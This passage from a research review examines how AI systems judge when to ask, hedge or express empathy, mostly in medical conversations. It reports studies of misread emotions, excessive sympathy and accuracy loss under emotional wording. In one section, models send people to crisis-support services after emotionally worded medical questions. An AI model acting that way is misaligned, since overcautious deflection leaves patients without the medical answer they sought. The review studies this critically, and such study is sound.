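### Guessing, hedging or asking about message B

*Value of Information* (2026) calls this choice the clarify-or-commit problem and treats it as a calculation. Let b(θ) be the probability that the user's situation is θ, and U(a, θ) the value of response a in that situation. The value of responding now is

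V_now = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) U(a, θ)

If V_q is the expected value of responding after the user has had a chance to answer question q, and c is the cost of asking, then the net value of the question is

Net(q) = V_q − V_now − c

The system asks the question with the highest net value, if that value is above zero. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar rule, with a penalty for length that is zero for a short question and large for a very long one. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a related quantity, expected regret, to model when people choose to ask.

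This example uses the three situations and probabilities above for message B, and assigns a value of 10 to a reply that correctly identifies the situation. All the values here are invented.

- Confident guess: "Breakups are so painful. I'm sorry." This is worth 10 if it is right and −5 if it is wrong, because the user feels misread and has to correct the system. Its expected value is 0.40 × 10 − 0.60 × 5 = 1.
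- Hedged reply: "I'm sorry. Whatever happened, it sounds like a hard day." This is worth 4 in every situation.
- Question: "I'm sorry you're upset. What happened?" Suppose 62% of users answer, as in Li and colleagues' trial, and that their answer leads to a reply worth 10. If they don't answer, the kind words are still worth 2. Asking costs 1. The expected value is 0.62 × 10 + 0.38 × 2 − 1 = 5.96.

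The hedged reply is the best immediate response, so V_now is 4. V_q is 6.96, so the question's net value is 6.96 − 4 − 1 = 1.96, and the system should ask it.

The exercise is mainly useful for showing how the best choice depends on the numbers. Hedging would be better than asking if fewer than about 38% of users answered, or if the penalty for asking were 3 instead of 1, as it might be for someone who is exhausted or has already answered several questions. A confident guess is the best choice only when it has more than about a 73% chance of being right. The guess for Message A easily passes that threshold, so under the same rule its writer would not have to explain why they are ashamed.

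The penalty for a wrong guess matters just as much. If it were 0 instead of −5, guessing would be worth 4 and tie with hedging. Developers may underestimate this penalty because a warm reply tends to look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the facts. *I Understand How You Feel* warns that language models may validate users' feelings too early, too often or without enough evidence.

A good reply can also combine a question with tentative suggestions. In one FACET example, a user feels uncomfortable because their manager keeps praising a new colleague. Lv and colleagues mark down the question "Is the discomfort mainly because you think the task allocation is unfair?", which assumes a cause and invites a yes or no. They prefer a reply that asks what the discomfort is like and suggests it might be unfairness, "feeling unseen", or something else. This shows some understanding, gives the user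 words to choose from, and makes it easy to reject them all.

### Keeping several possibilities open

Supporters of inference can fairly object that a system doesn't have to commit to one emotion early. RECAP, for example, rates five to seven emotions by how likely they are. With a similar list for message B, a system could ask a question if its best guess had a probability of only 0.40. Inference would then support asking, since a system needs some idea of the possible answers to judge whether a question is worthwhile.

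This is a good answer to the problem in the arithmetic above if three conditions hold. The list has to include causes as well as emotions, because a system can't learn what happened from "sad" or "worried" alone. The later steps have to use the whole list, not just the top entry. The ratings have to be calibrated, so that guesses rated at 0.40 are right about 40% of the time.

There is some reason to doubt that the spread of a model's answers is a good measure of how unsure it should be. Sun and colleagues tested whether models' answers varied most where people's interpretations of an event differed most. Five readers had rated each event on 22 questions, and four open models each answered several times. The question on which a model's answers varied most was also the one readers disagreed on most in only 3% to 5% of cases, about what picking a question at random would achieve (4.5%). However,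 the models were fairly small, and disagreement between readers is different from uncertainty about one person.

### Tests on real conversations

Researchers could settle these questions by comparing models' inferences with users' own reports, using conversations that the users would have had anyway. Two recent studies come close to doing this.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems could tell from a user's next message if the previous reply had dissatisfied them. It used 107 real ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a system ranks the dissatisfied messages above the others. Random ranking would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9%, and the best methods scored about 33%.

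One dissatisfied user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER", which on its own could be an ordinary instruction. The dissatisfied users in this dataset showed only faint signs of their reaction in their messages. One method improved from 20.0% to 32.8% when it could compare each message with the user's previous one, so a change in how someone writes may reveal more than the words themselves. The dataset is small, though, and annoyance with a chatbot's answer is narrower than grief or fear.

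*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied feelings about everyday life. For two weeks, 19 people used PAIR, a companion built on Claude Opus 4.8, in 1,093 sessions. They described an event and rated their feelings from 1 to 9 before seeing anything from the system, which estimated those feelings separately.

| What PAIR estimated | Correlation with users' ratings | Average error, in points |
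|---|---|---|
| How pleasant or unpleasant they felt | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| How much in control they felt | 0.54 | 1.30 |
| How calm or agitated they felt | 0.24 | 1.65 |

PAIR was therefore fairly good at estimating whether someone felt good or bad, but poor at estimating how worked up they were. One participant explained, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." PAIR received only text, even when people spoke to it, so it could not use their tone of voice. Its estimates came from a structured prompt that had it reason explicitly about how the person saw the event. Without those reasoning steps, the same model had a correlation of 0.64 for pleasantness, so they helped only slightly.

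Fourteen participants described times when PAIR identified a feeling or its cause from an account with little emotional language. This is encouraging, but PAIR also had information from an interview about each person's life and notes from earlier sessions. Some participants adapted to PAIR too. One began stating her emotions explicitly, and another softened her wording because PAIR kept exaggerating her feelings.

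The accuracy of PAIR's estimates barely correlated with how well people felt it understood them (correlations between −0.01 and 0.10). One reason is that people rated its understanding highly in 96% of sessions, which leaves little variation to explain. Another may be that PAIR asked questions before it gave advice, so the conversation could correct an early misreading. Fourteen participants said these questions helped it reach an accurate interpretation, and one deliberately kept their opening messages short to invite questions.

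Asking questions didn't fully remove the problem, because PAIR chose them partly based on what it had inferred. One participant said that after a misreading the questions were not on "the right track". In the few sessions where people wrote a correction, their mood fell by 0.27 points on average, while it rose by 0.56 points in the other sessions. The app requested corrections only after people rated its understanding low, so the misreading may not have caused the drop in mood.

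PAIR's users had signed up to talk about emotional events, which makes them more like the speakers in EmpatheticDialogues than like most assistant users. They also rated their feelings without recording the cause. A better test would sample ordinary conversations with a general assistant, with permission, and ask users privately soon afterwards what, if anything, they had felt and why. It would need to include people who felt nothing, since a system that detects distress in every conversation would otherwise score well. Researchers could then check how often a model's top guess was right and whether its stated probabilities were accurate.

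For ambiguous messages, the assistant could choose at random between a confident guess, a hedged reply and a question, and users could rate how well it had understood them. The results would have to include users who ignored the question, because it burdened them without helping them. The ratings would replace the invented values for message B with measured ones, including how likely a guess has to be before it is better than asking.

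## When the medical facts carry the emotional weight

The writer of message C, the liver transplant recipient whose creatinine has risen twice, has said what happened and what they want to know. Replying "What happened?" suits message B, but here the system would appear not to have read the message. The message doesn't show how much the news matters, because that depends on medical facts, which the writer may know very well or not at all.

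### What the methods would do with message C

Cause detection would stop at the first step with message C, because Poria and colleagues' detector starts from an utterance that already has an emotion label, and most readers would call this message neutral. If a classifier labelled it "anxious" anyway, the detector might reasonably mark "my creatinine has risen twice" as the cause, but only a reader who knows what creatinine is would understand why that explains the anxiety.

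Commonsense inference wouldn't supply the missing knowledge. ATOMIC covers everyday events, and none of the five relations that empathetic systems use records how dangerous an event is. For message C, COMET might produce "worried" for xReact and "to see a doctor" for xWant (both invented examples), but it could produce the same two for a sore throat.

A large language model has far more medical knowledge, but an obvious association can still mislead it. The word "transplant" suggests rejection, so a model might tell the user that they must be afraid of losing the new liver. That sympathetic guess would alarm the user about the wrong organ, because a rise in creatinine points to the kidneys, which tacrolimus, a common anti-rejection drug, can harm. A doctor might first think of checking the tacrolimus dose.

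The message also leaves out the test results. A creatinine level that went from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 1.0 milligrams per decilitre might reflect ordinary variation, while one that went from 1.0 to 1.6 and then 2.4 would need urgent attention. A doctor would ask for the numbers and would also learn from them how serious the reply should sound. Unlike a question about feelings, a question about the numbers makes sense to a patient who has no feelings to report.

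### Openings for empathy in medical conversations

Researchers who study consultations faced this problem long before it arose with chatbots. They use the term empathic opportunity for something a patient says that a clinician could answer with empathy. *Evaluating relationships between lung cancer stigma, anxiety* (2021) counts statements of emotion, challenge or progress as empathic opportunities. "I'm scared" would be an emotion, "I can't manage the stairs any more" a challenge, and "I've stopped smoking" progress. *Examining the role of pre‐visit anxiety on patient uncertainty* (2024), a study of breast cancer consultations, counts only direct expressions of emotions such as fear, worry or relief.

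The number of opportunities counted depends heavily on the definition. Under the narrower definition, 69% of the breast cancer consultations contained one to three opportunities. At a US veterans' hospital, researchers using a broader definition found 384 in 20 recorded consultations between patients with lung cancer and their surgeons or oncologists, or about 19 per visit. These included worries about dying, symptoms, smoking, treatment decisions, mistrust of medical care, and confusion about the state of the cancer. Message C might count only under the broader definition.

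The doctors at the veterans' hospital responded with empathy to 39 of the 384 opportunities, or 10%. More often they turned to medical questions and statements. Half of their empathic responses came in the last third of the visit, although patients had raised concerns throughout. Such low rates are common. In *Providing Support to Patients in Emotional Encounters*, Hsu, Saha and colleagues (2012) report that studies have repeatedly found clinicians missing 70–90% of their chances to express empathy. They analysed 47 visits to find out what clinicians do instead, hoping to understand why empathy is so rare.

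Part of the reason is that patients express feelings more often through subtle, indirect cues than through direct statements, according to *Emotions & Empathy*, a clinical textbook chapter from UW Pressbooks. Relias Media's *Physicians must tap into patients' emotions*, a report on an earlier study in the Journal of the American Medical Association, adds that many patients look for permission before they speak up. A doctor who changes the subject, probably without noticing, in effect refuses that permission. Doctors respond more warmly to easier openings. Haque, Banerjee and colleagues' study of 56 patients with lung cancer, *Structured analysis of empathic opportunities and physician responses*, found that doctors were most likely to respond with high empathy when a patient reported progress.

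A missed opportunity isn't always neglect, though. *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* (2026) covers written messages, which are closer to what a chatbot receives. Clinicians sent no direct reply to 130 of 576 opportunities (23%). In a sample of 30 of these, clinicians probably saw no need to reply to nine, for example because the patient was only giving an update. In another seven, they had acted on the concern, for instance by phoning the patient. A phone call may help more than "I'm sorry you have to deal with that", but a count of empathic replies would leave it out.

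The figures also vary with what researchers count as a response. Clinicians ignored the patient's emotional expression in only 5% of their responses in the HIV clinics described in aidsmap's *Does your patient living with HIV need advice, empathy, or something different?* This doesn't contradict the 10% from the veterans' hospital, because a response can engage with a concern without expressing empathy.

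A model trained on doctors' replies would learn to skip the same openings for empathy that the doctors skip. It would be just as risky to assume that a patient needed no empathy because the doctor's reply showed none.

### Emotions with a bodily cause

Drugs and illness can cause emotional states that aren't reactions to events in the person's life. Steroids such as prednisone, which many transplant recipients take, can cause irritability, sleeplessness, elation or low mood. After a stroke, some people have pseudobulbar affect, which means bouts of crying or laughter that they can't control and that don't match how they feel.

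Methods that look for an emotional event would probably miss a medical cause. Suppose a user writes, "I've been snapping at my wife all week, and last night I cried at an advert. I started prednisone on Monday." A cause detector trained on ordinary conversation would tend to pick the wife or the advert. The likelier cause is the prednisone, but that sentence reads like background. If a stroke patient mentioned only the crying, the cause would be latent in RECCON's sense, and everyday experience wouldn't help a reader guess it.

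The mistake would change the advice as well as the tone. "You must be so sad" could be false for the stroke patient. The user on prednisone needs to know that the drug may be responsible, that they should tell the prescriber about the change, and that stopping suddenly can be dangerous. But a system that always blamed the drug would be no better, because people on steroids are often seriously ill and have real reasons to be upset. A good system would have to raise the drug as a possible cause without ruling out others.

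### Writing emotions into patients' questions

Researchers can address the shortage of stated feelings by adding them to existing conversations. Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, started from about 100,000 real exchanges on HealthCareMagic, one of the two sites Randhawa and colleagues used. For roughly half, GPT-4o mini rewrote the patient's question to express fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust, and rewrote the doctor's reply to soothe that emotion. For the rest, another model rewrote only the doctor's reply to make it more empathetic.

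In their illustration, a patient whose eardrum ruptured seven years ago writes "I hope this isn't too silly" and asks why the ear still hurts. The empathetic reply calls the patient's concern understandable before mentioning scar tissue. It also suggests that "we take a closer look at your ears", which a chatbot can't do.

Tsai and Chen trained a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters on these exchanges in several ways. The most effective for emotional tone was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Let X be the patient's question, Y⁺ the soothing reply, Y⁻ the doctor's original reply, and P₀ the model's probabilities before this training. The loss for one pair is

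L = −log σ( β log [P(Y⁺ | X) / P₀(Y⁺ | X)] − β log [P(Y⁻ | X) / P₀(Y⁻ | X)] )

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The real doctor's answer serves as the example to avoid, so the loss falls as that answer becomes less likely relative to the soothing reply. If β is 1, the loss starts at −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the soothing reply and halves that of the doctor's, the term in the brackets becomes log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

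A second model, built for emotion tasks, scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring the replies were. The average score was 0.54 for the untrained model, 0.64 when Tsai and Chen instructed it to respond emotionally, and 0.67 after preference training, so the instruction alone produced most of the gain. Replies overlapped less with the doctors' original replies after preference training (BLEU 1.41) than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data (BLEU 1.84). Tsai and Chen use this overlap to measure medical knowledge, but a wrong dose would barely change the score.

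More seriously, the rewriting turns messages like C into messages like A. The test questions were rewritten in the same way as the training questions, so a model could score well by responding to emotional words that the patient never wrote. The rewriting prompt also specified the emotion to add, instead of leaving it to be inferred from the medical situation. And it called for soothing the patient whatever the diagnosis, even though some patients should end the conversation worried enough to see a doctor that day.

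### A correct reply that felt distant

*EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) is a Japanese dataset about chronic illness that pairs emotions with medical situations. Crowdworkers drew on their own medical experiences to write 280 situations, ten for each of 28 emotion labels, and then wrote 4,125 short exchanges between a patient and a supporter. The labels include relief, pride and optimism, because people who live with an illness for years have good days as well as bad ones.

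Reviewers experienced in medical annotation removed or corrected emotionally unsuitable replies. When a patient complained angrily that the doctor didn't care about their suffering, one unsuitable reply agreed and told the patient to punch the doctor. Another was kind but unsuitable because it described how sad and lonely the patient must feel, when the patient had expressed anger.

She and colleagues then had several language models write replies to 100 of the situations. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the replies from OpenAI's o3-pro a perfect 5 for both general empathy and the sense of security they conveyed, while human raters gave them 4.03 and 3.87. In the cases where the two disagreed most, o3-pro's replies were polite, correct and constructive. One pointed out the patient's mistake and said it wasn't too late to put it right. Gemini scored the replies highly for their sound advice, but the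 human raters wanted the supporter to recognize the patient's stress first and felt the advice could add to the pressure.

o3-pro's human ratings were still around 4 out of 5, close to DeepSeek's, and they came from crowdworkers, not the patients who had lived through the situations. The result therefore doesn't make o3-pro a poor supporter, but it does show that a reply can be medically and grammatically faultless and still miss what a person wanted from it. However, EmplifAI began with an emotion, as EmpatheticDialogues did, and its supporters didn't discuss the medicine in depth. It can help a model respond to a patient's disappointment with a treatment, but it helps much less when a patient reports only a test result.

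### Sympathy for the complaint and none for the diagnosis

Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, studied 12 long, mainly medical conversations from a collection of 1,800. In these conversations, people role-played someone with given symptoms and used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to decide what to do. Two experts rated the models using a tool adapted from one that assesses how medical school applicants deal with patients.

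The models were nearly always polite, but their sensitivity varied. GPT-4o's sensitivity ratings were one positive, two neutral and one negative, and Llama 3's were two positive and two negative. When the models did express sympathy, it often came at the wrong time. They said they were "sorry to hear" about the first complaint, then presented alarming possibilities without similar acknowledgement.

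In one conversation, a user playing a 26-year-old new mother wrote that she was exhausted and short of breath. The model replied that these were common symptoms of angina or a heart attack. It didn't address how frightening that would be or first ask questions that might have pointed to a less serious cause. When she later asked whether her situation was urgent, it couldn't answer. In another conversation, the user wrote only "I have a pain in my tummy", and the model's reply began, "Sorry to hear that!"

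In the first of these conversations, the most distressing statement came from the model. Methods that infer an emotion and its cause from what the user has said can't catch this, because the user hasn't read it yet. A system would need to check its own draft for what the news would mean to someone hearing it for the first time. For message C, "This may mean your kidneys are failing" needs care even if the patient was calm when writing.

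Amelung and colleagues doubt that more condolences would solve the problem. Not everyone wants a machine to express feelings, and some users typed single words or changed the subject without explanation, as they might with a search engine. The researchers would prefer models to gather relevant background and provide context that balances alarming statements. The models were worst at this kind of organizing. They left users to sort through conflicting information and judge the urgency themselves while coping with fear.

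The study is too small to give reliable rates, the models are old, and people acting out symptoms have less to fear than patients. Its observation about timing is still useful, because an empathy score for a whole conversation would count the early "sorry to hear that" and could hide the later silence.

### More caring than doctors

Other models make the opposite mistake. In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) compared doctors' answers with those of five language models. They used a classifier to identify the strongest of 28 emotions in each answer.

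About 50 of the questions came from iCliniq, where patients write to doctors. "Caring" was the strongest emotion in 33% of the doctors' answers, 82% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 92% of GPT-5's, although neither model had instructions to be empathetic. The gap was wider in a second set of questions, where caring was strongest in 8% of the human answers and in up to 76% of the models' texts. That comparison is less fair because the human answers came from US government health websites, and readers don't expect reference material to express concern.

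Barone and colleagues balanced the iCliniq sample by urgency, with ten questions at each of five levels. If GPT-5's answers were mainly caring for 92% of the 50 questions, at most four were not, so at least six of the ten least urgent questions received a mainly caring answer. GPT-5 evidently used this tone for minor problems as well as serious ones.

The doctors' 33% isn't a reliable standard, because doctors often miss openings for empathy in recorded consultations. A rough alternative comes from Randhawa and colleagues' annotators, who thought that 52% of the questions they agreed on called for an emotional reaction. Half of their questions also came from iCliniq. By that standard, the doctors expressed too little care and GPT-5 too much. The comparison is loose, because the two samples differ and a classifier's strongest emotion isn't the same as a human judgement of need.

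The classifiers can also misclassify medical language. A related classifier, which sorts text from "very negative" to "very positive", put 82% of Claude's answers to the government-website questions in the most negative class. Barone and colleagues attribute this to the answers' cautious, hedged wording rather than to any emotion in them.

### The costs of silence and of sympathy

Both mistakes can do harm. A patient whose fear goes unacknowledged may stop mentioning it. Acknowledging a feeling doesn't seem to take clinicians much time. In the HIV clinics that aidsmap describes, visits were about four minutes shorter on average when clinicians explicitly addressed the patient's emotion. The empathy may not be the reason, since clinicians may find it easier to respond to emotion in straightforward visits.

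Unwanted sympathy is often harmless in ordinary conversation, but in medicine it also suggests how serious a result is. A patient who asks about a slightly raised liver enzyme and reads "I'm so sorry you're going through this" may reasonably think the result is worse than it is. A breezy reply to a dangerous result can be just as misleading. Randhawa and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes overreacted to vivid but minor symptoms, and a reply based on that judgement could frighten someone who had been calm.

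Let p be the probability that the patient needs an acknowledgement, m the harm of leaving it out, and u the harm of including it when it isn't wanted. Including it is the better choice when

p > u / (u + m)

If m is 4 and u is 1, an acknowledgement is worthwhile when the chance that the patient needs it is above 20%. If sympathy could also alarm the patient needlessly, raising u to 4, the threshold becomes 50%. These values are invented, but they show why a rule that suits a general chatbot may lead to too much sympathy in answers to medical questions.

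A reply can avoid much of this trade-off by acknowledging the stakes without naming a feeling. "Two rises in a row after a transplant are worth checking promptly, so call your transplant team today" would suit both a terrified patient and one used to such results. A doctor can also check whether it is true, which isn't possible with sympathy. Some patients would find it too dry, so a second sentence could offer to talk through what the results might mean.

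### Emotional wording and medical accuracy

When patients do express distress, it can affect the medical answer itself. Shi and colleagues took 1,664 test questions on subjects including medicine and mathematics, and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after each one. They tested six model versions based on Llama and DeepSeek models with about 8 billion parameters.

Accuracy on open-ended medical reasoning fell in five of the six models. The standard Llama model fell the most, from 43% to 29%, and sometimes directed people to crisis-support services when they had asked a medical question in an emotional way. Scores on multiple-choice medical questions changed by no more than four percentage points. The models apparently still had the medical knowledge, but the emotion in a question could keep them from using it in an open-ended answer.

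The same remarks made the models more honest. Shi and colleagues used a test that records a model's stated belief and then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure. Honesty scores rose in all six versions, by 5 to 24 percentage points. Desperate remarks produced the largest gains in the Llama versions, but in two of the three they also caused the largest losses in medical reasoning. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotional wording can make a model more careful, so that it puts honest help ahead of agreement. Too much caution would also explain the referrals to crisis services.

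An instruction to sound warm can do similar damage. Telling Llama to be warm in every reply cut its score on the medical reasoning test from 43% to 22%, although the same instruction had improved its performance on school mathematics. Today's leading models are much stronger and may lose far less. Even a small loss would be troubling in medicine, because a patient who wrote "I'm desperate" would get a worse answer than one who sent only the facts.

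Training on examples that matched the test tasks helped. Llama's accuracy under emotional wording then fell by only about four points, whether the examples were always warm or varied in tone, and one DeepSeek version improved by three points. Another precaution would be to settle the medical answer from the facts alone and deal with the tone afterwards. A system would have to separate the two carefully, because "I can't stop crying" may be a symptom as well as an expression of distress.

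### Patients who preferred the AI's words

The best evidence against these worries comes from patients. *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, a 2026 summary from the Center to Advance Palliative Care, describes research in which patients with cancer preferred empathic statements written by AI to those written by palliative care physicians. These physicians specialize in serious illness and could be expected to write such statements well. The AI's more positive language may explain part of the preference.

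The result appears to come from a Mayo Clinic study. Its registry entry, Veeva's *Patient preferences in empathetic communication by AI vs human authorship*, lists 202 patients. According to Syfrah (2025), each patient saw two brief statements about having cancer, one by an AI and one by a palliative care physician, both working from the same instructions. Half of the surveys showed which statement the AI had written.

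Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) likewise found, in *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses*, that people with cancer rated chatbots' answers as more empathetic than doctors'. The pattern extends beyond cancer. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a systematic review, found eight studies that measured empathy, and in most of them the models' answers scored at least as well as the doctors'. In one, 64 patients rated answers to 100 real questions without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT averaged 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the doctors averaged 2.70.

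These impressive results make it hard to argue that patients will find an AI's words hollow. We learn less from them about message C, because both writers in the Mayo Clinic study knew that the reader had cancer and didn't have to work out whether the situation called for empathy. A model that writes better words of comfort than a specialist can still use them in a conversation that doesn't call for them. The apparent appeal of positive language also fits poorly with EmplifAI, where optimistic replies could feel distant. Perhaps patients welcome positive wording in a short statement of support, but less so when it comes with a list of things to do.

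The preference isn't universal either. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025), a panel of patients gave a chatbot and doctors the same median empathy score, 4 out of 5, on educational questions about cancer, though the doctors received more of the higher ratings. On questions about medical decisions, raters found the chatbot's answers not trustworthy or only slightly trustworthy in 49% of ratings, compared with 7% for the doctors' answers. Message C asks for a decision, and a patient who doubts the advice about repeating the test may take little comfort from a warm opening.

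In another patient trial, Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary discharge note from an emergency eye clinic with one that GPT-5 had written from the same clinical facts, and reached the conclusion in their title, *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*. Knowing who wrote a message also seems to matter a little. HealthDay's *Adults Prefer Messages Written by AI in Communication With Doctors* reports that people felt 0.43 points more cared for by AI-written messages, but were about 0.1 points less satisfied when told that AI had written them.

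### Editing a doctor's reply

If models are good with words and doctors are better placed to judge the stakes, they could share the work. Barone and colleagues also had each model rewrite the doctors' answers to be clearer and more supportive without changing the medical content. They measured how close each rewrite stayed to the original by the cosine similarity of the texts' vectors, where 1 is a perfect match. The rewrites scored between 0.84 and 0.93, while answers the models wrote from scratch mostly scored around 0.8. Patients preferred the rewrites to the doctors' originals for both clarity and emotional tone. In a separate assessment of the answers' medical qualities, no model did better than the doctors.

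This is good evidence that editing keeps the general meaning, but it doesn't establish that the medical content is unchanged. Barone and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can miss details such as an incorrect dose. "Repeat the test in two days" and "Repeat the test in two weeks" would probably get very similar vectors, yet the timing is the most important part of the answer to message C. A program could compare every number, drug name and deadline in the two versions, and the doctor could read the edited reply before sending it.

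Having a model edit doctors' answers doesn't solve the problem of excessive emotion either. When the model Mixtral rewrote the iCliniq doctors' answers, "caring" became the strongest emotion in 92% of them, up from 33% in the originals. The doctors may have left some answers plain for good reason. A better approach would be for the doctor to mark whether the patient needs an acknowledgement and for the model only to word it.

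Doctors can also revise AI drafts. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026) examined explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Health professionals rated an estimated 85% of the doctor-revised AI drafts at least 4 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 43% of the texts that doctors wrote alone and 42% of the unrevised AI drafts. The AI had no advantage by itself, even though the need for empathy was obvious. A second round of work might improve anyone's writing, but the doctors who revised these drafts also understood what the family was facing.

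### Severity and the patient's own account

None of these studies records both how serious the problem was and what the patient felt about it. Lay annotators can misjudge how serious a problem is, and even an experienced doctor can only guess what the patient felt. RECAP's test had oncology fellows as raters, but its cancer cases were invented, so there was no patient to ask. A convincing study would collect both facts separately for the same message.

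Patients could agree to take part when they write to their clinic through its website. Before anyone replied, they would privately record what they felt, why, and whether they wanted the reply to acknowledge it. At least two clinicians with access to the medical record would rate the severity and urgency of the problem without seeing the patient's account. This would sort the messages into four groups, which probably need different replies.

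| | Patient reports distress | Patient reports no distress |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians judge the problem serious | Acknowledge the fear and explain what to do now | Make the seriousness clear without telling the patient how they feel |
| Clinicians judge the problem minor | Take the worry seriously and explain why the risk is low | Answer the question |

Systems that rely on emotional wording should do worst with distressed patients who write calmly, and systems that rely on medical severity should do worst with patients frightened by something minor. Message C could belong in any of the four groups, depending on the test results and who wrote it.

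The study could then test replies as well as labels. Each patient would randomly receive a reply with the facts alone, the facts with an expression of sympathy, or the facts with a plain statement of how serious the problem is. A clinician would review every reply before it was sent. Patients would rate how well understood they felt, and researchers would later check whether they had followed the advice, such as repeating a blood test on time.

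Parts of this have been done before. Kuchinad, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Which clinician responses to emotion are associated with more positive patient experiences*, drew on 1,817 medical visits to compare how clinicians responded to emotion in 69 patients who rated their care as poor and 69 who rated it highly. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, independently varied who wrote an answer and who readers were told had written it, which would show how much of any effect came from the words.

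The main practical difficulty is getting enough messages. If one in ten came from a patient with a serious problem who felt no distress, 1,000 messages would yield about 100 such messages, or 33 for each type of reply, which would be enough to detect only large differences. Researchers could use clinicians' severity ratings to recruit more of the serious cases, but they couldn't select for distress without asking every patient first.
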